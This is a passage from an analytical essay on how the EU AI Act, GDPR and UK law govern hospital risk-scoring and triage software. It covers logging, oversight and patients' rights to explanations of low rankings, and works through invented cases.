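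The invented ward list is harder to classify. It is used to send an emergency team, but to patients who are already in hospital, and the Act doesn't define an emergency. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. That could include a public insurer's score for an extra care programme. A transplant score fits less easily, because everyone on the waiting list is already eligible for a transplant.

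Adding a doctor to review the output doesn't take a system out of either category. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement by itself doesn't change the classification of a system listed in Annex III. In American law, by contrast, a doctor's ability to review a recommendation helps exclude software from device regulation. Annex III has an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but it doesn't cover software that profiles people, and predicting a patient's health from his record is a form of profiling. Splitting a product into a score and a separate sorting program doesn't avoid the classification either, because the Commission would assess the two together if their joint output materially influenced decisions about individuals.

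### Does a regression count as AI?

The Act defines AI as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions", as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page. The National Early Warning Score almost certainly doesn't meet this definition, because people set its ranges and points. A logistic regression could qualify, because a computer calculates its weights from data on past patients.

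The Commission's guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025, make this less certain. They list linear and logistic regression among established methods that may fall outside the Act because they don't go beyond basic data processing. But the passage concerns systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, so it may not apply to a regression that predicts sepsis. The guidelines also don't bind the courts. The 2026 amending law lists types of AI for the bodies that will assess them, including machine learning on structured data, such as a table of blood results. But that list only sorts systems that already count as AI, so it doesn't establish whether a regression does.

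If the Act excludes regressions, it would have covered the Pittsburgh neural network but not the logistic regression, although both probably learned that asthma lowers risk. It would cover Epic's second sepsis model but not the first, which performed worse. Exempting simple formulas makes some sense because anyone with the weights can check them, but patients and their doctors couldn't follow the UK liver score, which is also a regression, without outside help.

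A regression outside the Act could still be a medical device. Data protection law would also apply, because it covers automated decisions made by any method.

### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them.

| Route | Example | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|---|
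| Annex III | Emergency department triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device | Sepsis or deterioration warnings | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation cites late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking systems as reasons for the delay.

A triage tool can qualify by both routes. Osborne Clarke reads the draft guidelines as applying both sets of duties at once, which suggests such a tool must meet the earlier deadline. The amending law isn't explicit about this. It only adds that the maker should have the product assessed under the device procedure.

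Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private hospital could install a triage system in November 2027 and use it for years without the duties ever applying. For systems intended for public authorities, makers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, but it may be unclear whether a particular public hospital counts as a public authority. The exemption also doesn't specify whether retraining a model on new patients counts as a significant design change.

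The duties for medical devices could be reduced before they take effect. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, manufacturers lobbied for a single set of rules, and the European Parliament proposed moving devices out of the part of the Act where the duties apply directly. The final compromise rejected this but lets the Commission drop individual requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move devices out of that part of the Act, and according to Osborne Clarke, the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to AI devices.

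### A duty to log, with few details

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets no further requirements for most systems.

The EU AI Act specifies the minimum contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. No such minimum applies to hospital software, whichever route leads to it being classed as high-risk.

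Extending this list to hospitals wouldn't help much with low ranks, because it requires keeping the input data only when a search has found a match. A hospital following the same rule would keep the data behind each alarm and discard the data behind each low score, much as the tetanus pilot in Ho Chi Minh City did.

A developer might therefore argue that "ward job ran at 02:00, no errors" is an adequate log entry for patient B. That entry would probably not serve the log's stated purposes, because an investigator could hardly identify a risk from old blood results without knowing which results the model used. Still, a hospital that wants records of the input values, the model version and the other patients' scores would be safer requiring them in its contract.

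*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that a log of inputs, outputs and versions is not enough where people and software decide together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible for what. If B's doctor told a nurse that the score looked wrong, and the nurse assumed that the emergency team already knew, even a perfect record of the calculation would not show either.

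Article 26 requires a hospital to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. A similar six-month minimum applies to the supplier if the logs stay on its computers. Six months is long enough for most internal investigations but may be too short for a family who first hear about the score a year later.

### Instructions and oversight

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that users can interpret the output. Makers must also supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and explain how to collect and read the logs. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover accuracy for particular groups of patients and the input data the system needs. Much of this resembles the American label that developers will no longer have to provide.

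The description of input data could help B more than the rest of the instructions. The Act requires hospitals to follow the instructions and to make sure that the data they control are relevant to the system's purpose. If the maker of the ward model specifies that a lactate result must be no more than four hours old, ranking B on a nine-hour-old result would breach the instructions, and someone would have a reason to build a check for old results. But if the instructions ask only for "the latest available lactate", the hospital has followed them by using the nine-hour-old result when there is no newer one.

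Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Article 26 requires hospitals to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The study by Jabbour and colleagues of withheld predictions suggests that warnings about automation bias may achieve little by themselves.

Authority may matter more, and B's doctor has none over the emergency team. A hospital could formally satisfy the article by naming one senior manager as overseer, even if that manager leaves at six and the list is used all night.

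### Who gets an explanation under Article 86?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a patient, rather than her doctor, the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the hospital of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only if the hospital based the decision on the system's output and the decision has significant effects that the patient considers harmful to her health, safety or rights.

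According to the European Commission's page for *Article 86*, the right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III. A patient whom triage software ranks low in an emergency department could use this right, but one whom a survival or deterioration model ranks low on a ward generally couldn't if the model is high-risk only as a medical device, even though her risk of dying may be just as great. This difference comes from how the Act classifies products and has little to do with who needs an explanation.

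Even in the emergency department, a hospital might argue that it made no decision about her and only treated other people first while she waited. That argument would be weak if the software assigned her a level that determined her place in the queue, but a patient on a list that staff only consult would find it harder to identify a decision.

The right's starting date is also uncertain. The amending law postponed the rules that classify high-risk systems and the duties attached to them, but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A patient could therefore argue that she already has the right. A hospital would reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, and the hospital's reading seems stronger.

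### The older right in data protection law

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes "other EU law" to mean mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR restricts decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

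These rules apply only to decisions made by automated means alone, so they don't apply if staff take a real part in the decision. European data protection authorities don't count token involvement, so it would not be enough for a nurse to click "accept" on every rank without the power or information to change it. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender who receives it relies on it heavily.

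Whether the list or a person decides who waits would depend on how ward staff use the list. If the team simply visits the top two patients, the list has probably determined that B will wait, but if a senior nurse discusses it with the doctors first, a person has made that decision. Each time a doctor gets a patient moved up, the hospital has a stronger argument that staff make the decisions.

In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court explained what people can ask for. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her data. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, nor would a description of every step. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would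 have changed the result.

For B, this could be a single sentence saying that he would have ranked second if his recorded lactate had been above about 3.1. That is more useful than "low lactate" because it describes his rank and gives his doctor something to test. But it doesn't show that the sample was nine hours old. To find that out, he would also need the stored data, which he can request under the GDPR's general right of access whether or not a person took part in the decision.

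The ruling also requires a company that claims a trade secret, or wants to protect another person's data, to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side. National law can't rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. This procedure suits rankings well, because a judge could look at patient C's score and confirm patient B's place without showing C's record to B.

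The two rights together still leave a gap:

| | The software decides alone | Staff take a real part |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage system in Annex III | GDPR explanation | Article 86 explanation |
| Other medical device, such as a ward deterioration model | GDPR explanation | No specific right to an explanation |

Most hospital software is probably in the last cell, since hospitals almost always say that a clinician makes the final decision.

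### The rules in the United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law, but it kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the part on automated decisions, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved. The Act relaxed the restrictions on these decisions for most kinds of data but largely kept them for health data. People must be told about significant automated decisions, and must be able to comment on them, contest them and have a person review them. UK courts may take *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* into account but don't have to follow it.

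The national liver list would be a good test of what counts as human involvement in a decision. Surgeons decide whether to accept an offered liver, but only for the patient the computer has selected. It is hard to say which person was involved in the decision to pass over a patient in fortieth place. NHS Blood and Transplant could reply that people wrote the policy, registered the patients and sent in their results. No court appears to have ruled on this, and the patients who challenged the score did so mainly through research, journalism and the official review.

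Public bodies also publish descriptions of their software under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. UK government policy, rather than law, has required this of departments since 2024 and was later extended to many national bodies that serve the public. A record describes what a tool is for, how it works, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. The policy appears to cover NHS Blood and Transplant, but it doesn't require local hospitals to take part. Sarah Meredith could have learned from such a record that a score would determine her place on the list, but not what her score was.

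The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical software in Great Britain under rules from 2002, which are based on older EU law. These rules put many decision-support programs in the lowest risk class, so makers can certify the software themselves. Since June 2025, makers have had stronger duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. A maker can report a harmful low score only if someone connects the harm with the score. Great Britain still accepts devices approved under EU rules, so logging functions built for the AI Act may reach British hospitals without any British law requiring them.

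Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, find that British evaluation focuses on accuracy, data quality and technical reliability much more than on whether anyone can investigate a single case after a patient is harmed.

### What could the clinicians truthfully say?

In England, the duty of candour legally requires health care organisations to be open after an incident causes significant harm. The hospital must tell the patient what it knows, say what further enquiries it will make and apologise. Ibrahim and Hudson test this duty with an invented case.

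A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department feeling ill, tired and slightly confused. Her vital signs are borderline. Triage software rates her as low risk for sepsis, so senior doctors see patients with higher scores first. Hours later she develops septic shock. A review finds that she takes beta-blockers, which slow the heart, and that the model gave great weight to a fast pulse. The clinicians can't find out why her confusion had so little effect on the score, and the supplier refuses to disclose the model's weights.

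They could truthfully tell her that the software rated her as low risk, that this delayed her review, and that her tablets can hide a sign of sepsis. They couldn't say that the software ignored her confusion, because the confusion may have raised her score a little. They also couldn't say that a faster pulse would have changed her place in the queue, which is plausible but untested.

That would probably satisfy the legal duty, since it requires the facts the hospital knows. Ibrahim and Hudson accept that the duty doesn't demand certainty, but argue that doctors owe patients more. By their standard, a meaningful explanation includes the main clinical features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms and the model's reliability for similar patients. They consider it presumptively wrong to use software in high-risk care if it foreseeably prevents such an explanation. They distinguish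 ordinary uncertainty, which investigation might reduce, from opacity that comes from the system's design.

Their own case shows that the distinction can depend on the contract. With a log and access to the old version, the hospital could rerun the prediction without seeing any weights. Suppose the model gave her a 3% risk with her actual pulse of 84, and an alert required 10%. If rerunning it with a pulse of 115 gives 14%, the clinicians can tell her that a pulse that fast would have triggered the alert. Rerunning the model without her confusion in the data would show whether it had affected her score. The clinicians still couldn't tell her what her pulse would have been without the tablets, or whether earlier treatment would have prevented the shock.

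The best objection to Ibrahim and Hudson's position is that an opaque model might save more lives than a readable one. They accept that opacity is sometimes permissible, but say it is harder to justify as the risk rises. They also reply that human reasoning, though imperfect, can be questioned afterwards. That is true, but a tired nurse's memory of a decision may be less reliable than a replay of the algorithm's. The objection is also weaker against logging than against banning unreadable models, because a log doesn't make a model less accurate. Ibrahim and Hudson would require suppliers to provide tools for investigating harm, which seems easier to defend than requiring every high-risk model to be readable.

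The three-part explanation also leaves out the age of the data, the model version and the other patients in the queue that evening.

### The six questions under each rule

Here the AI Act column covers Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26, and assumes that they apply.

| Question | AI Act duties | Article 86 | EU data protection law | UK algorithm record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which data, and how old? | Data the system needs; actual values only if logged | Nothing specific | The patient's own data, if the hospital kept them | Kinds of data |
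| 2. Which version ran? | Only if logged | Nothing specific | The procedure actually applied | The version described, if stated |
| 3. Which target? | Intended purpose | Nothing specific | Principles applied | Purpose in general |
| 4. How did the inputs move this score? | Help with interpreting the output | Main elements of the decision | How different data would have changed the result | Nothing |
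| 5. Which ranking rule? | Nothing specific | Role of the software in the decision | The procedure that led to the result | How staff use the output |
| 6. How accurate for such patients? | Accuracy, sometimes by group | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | General performance |

The explanation in the data protection column is available only if the decision was fully automated. UK device rules don't directly give the patient any of these answers. The hospital could have to give any of them under the duty of candour, but only if it knows or finds out the answer.

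The data protection column is the most promising, but the GDPR protects only living people. If B dies, his family can't use it to ask for his score unless national law gives them a similar right. England's duty of candour does extend to someone acting for a patient who has died, so the family would hear what the hospital knows. If B survives and is thinking of suing, he can require the hospital to keep data he needs for his claim, even when it would otherwise delete them. He has to ask before the hospital deletes the log, which the AI Act may allow after six months.
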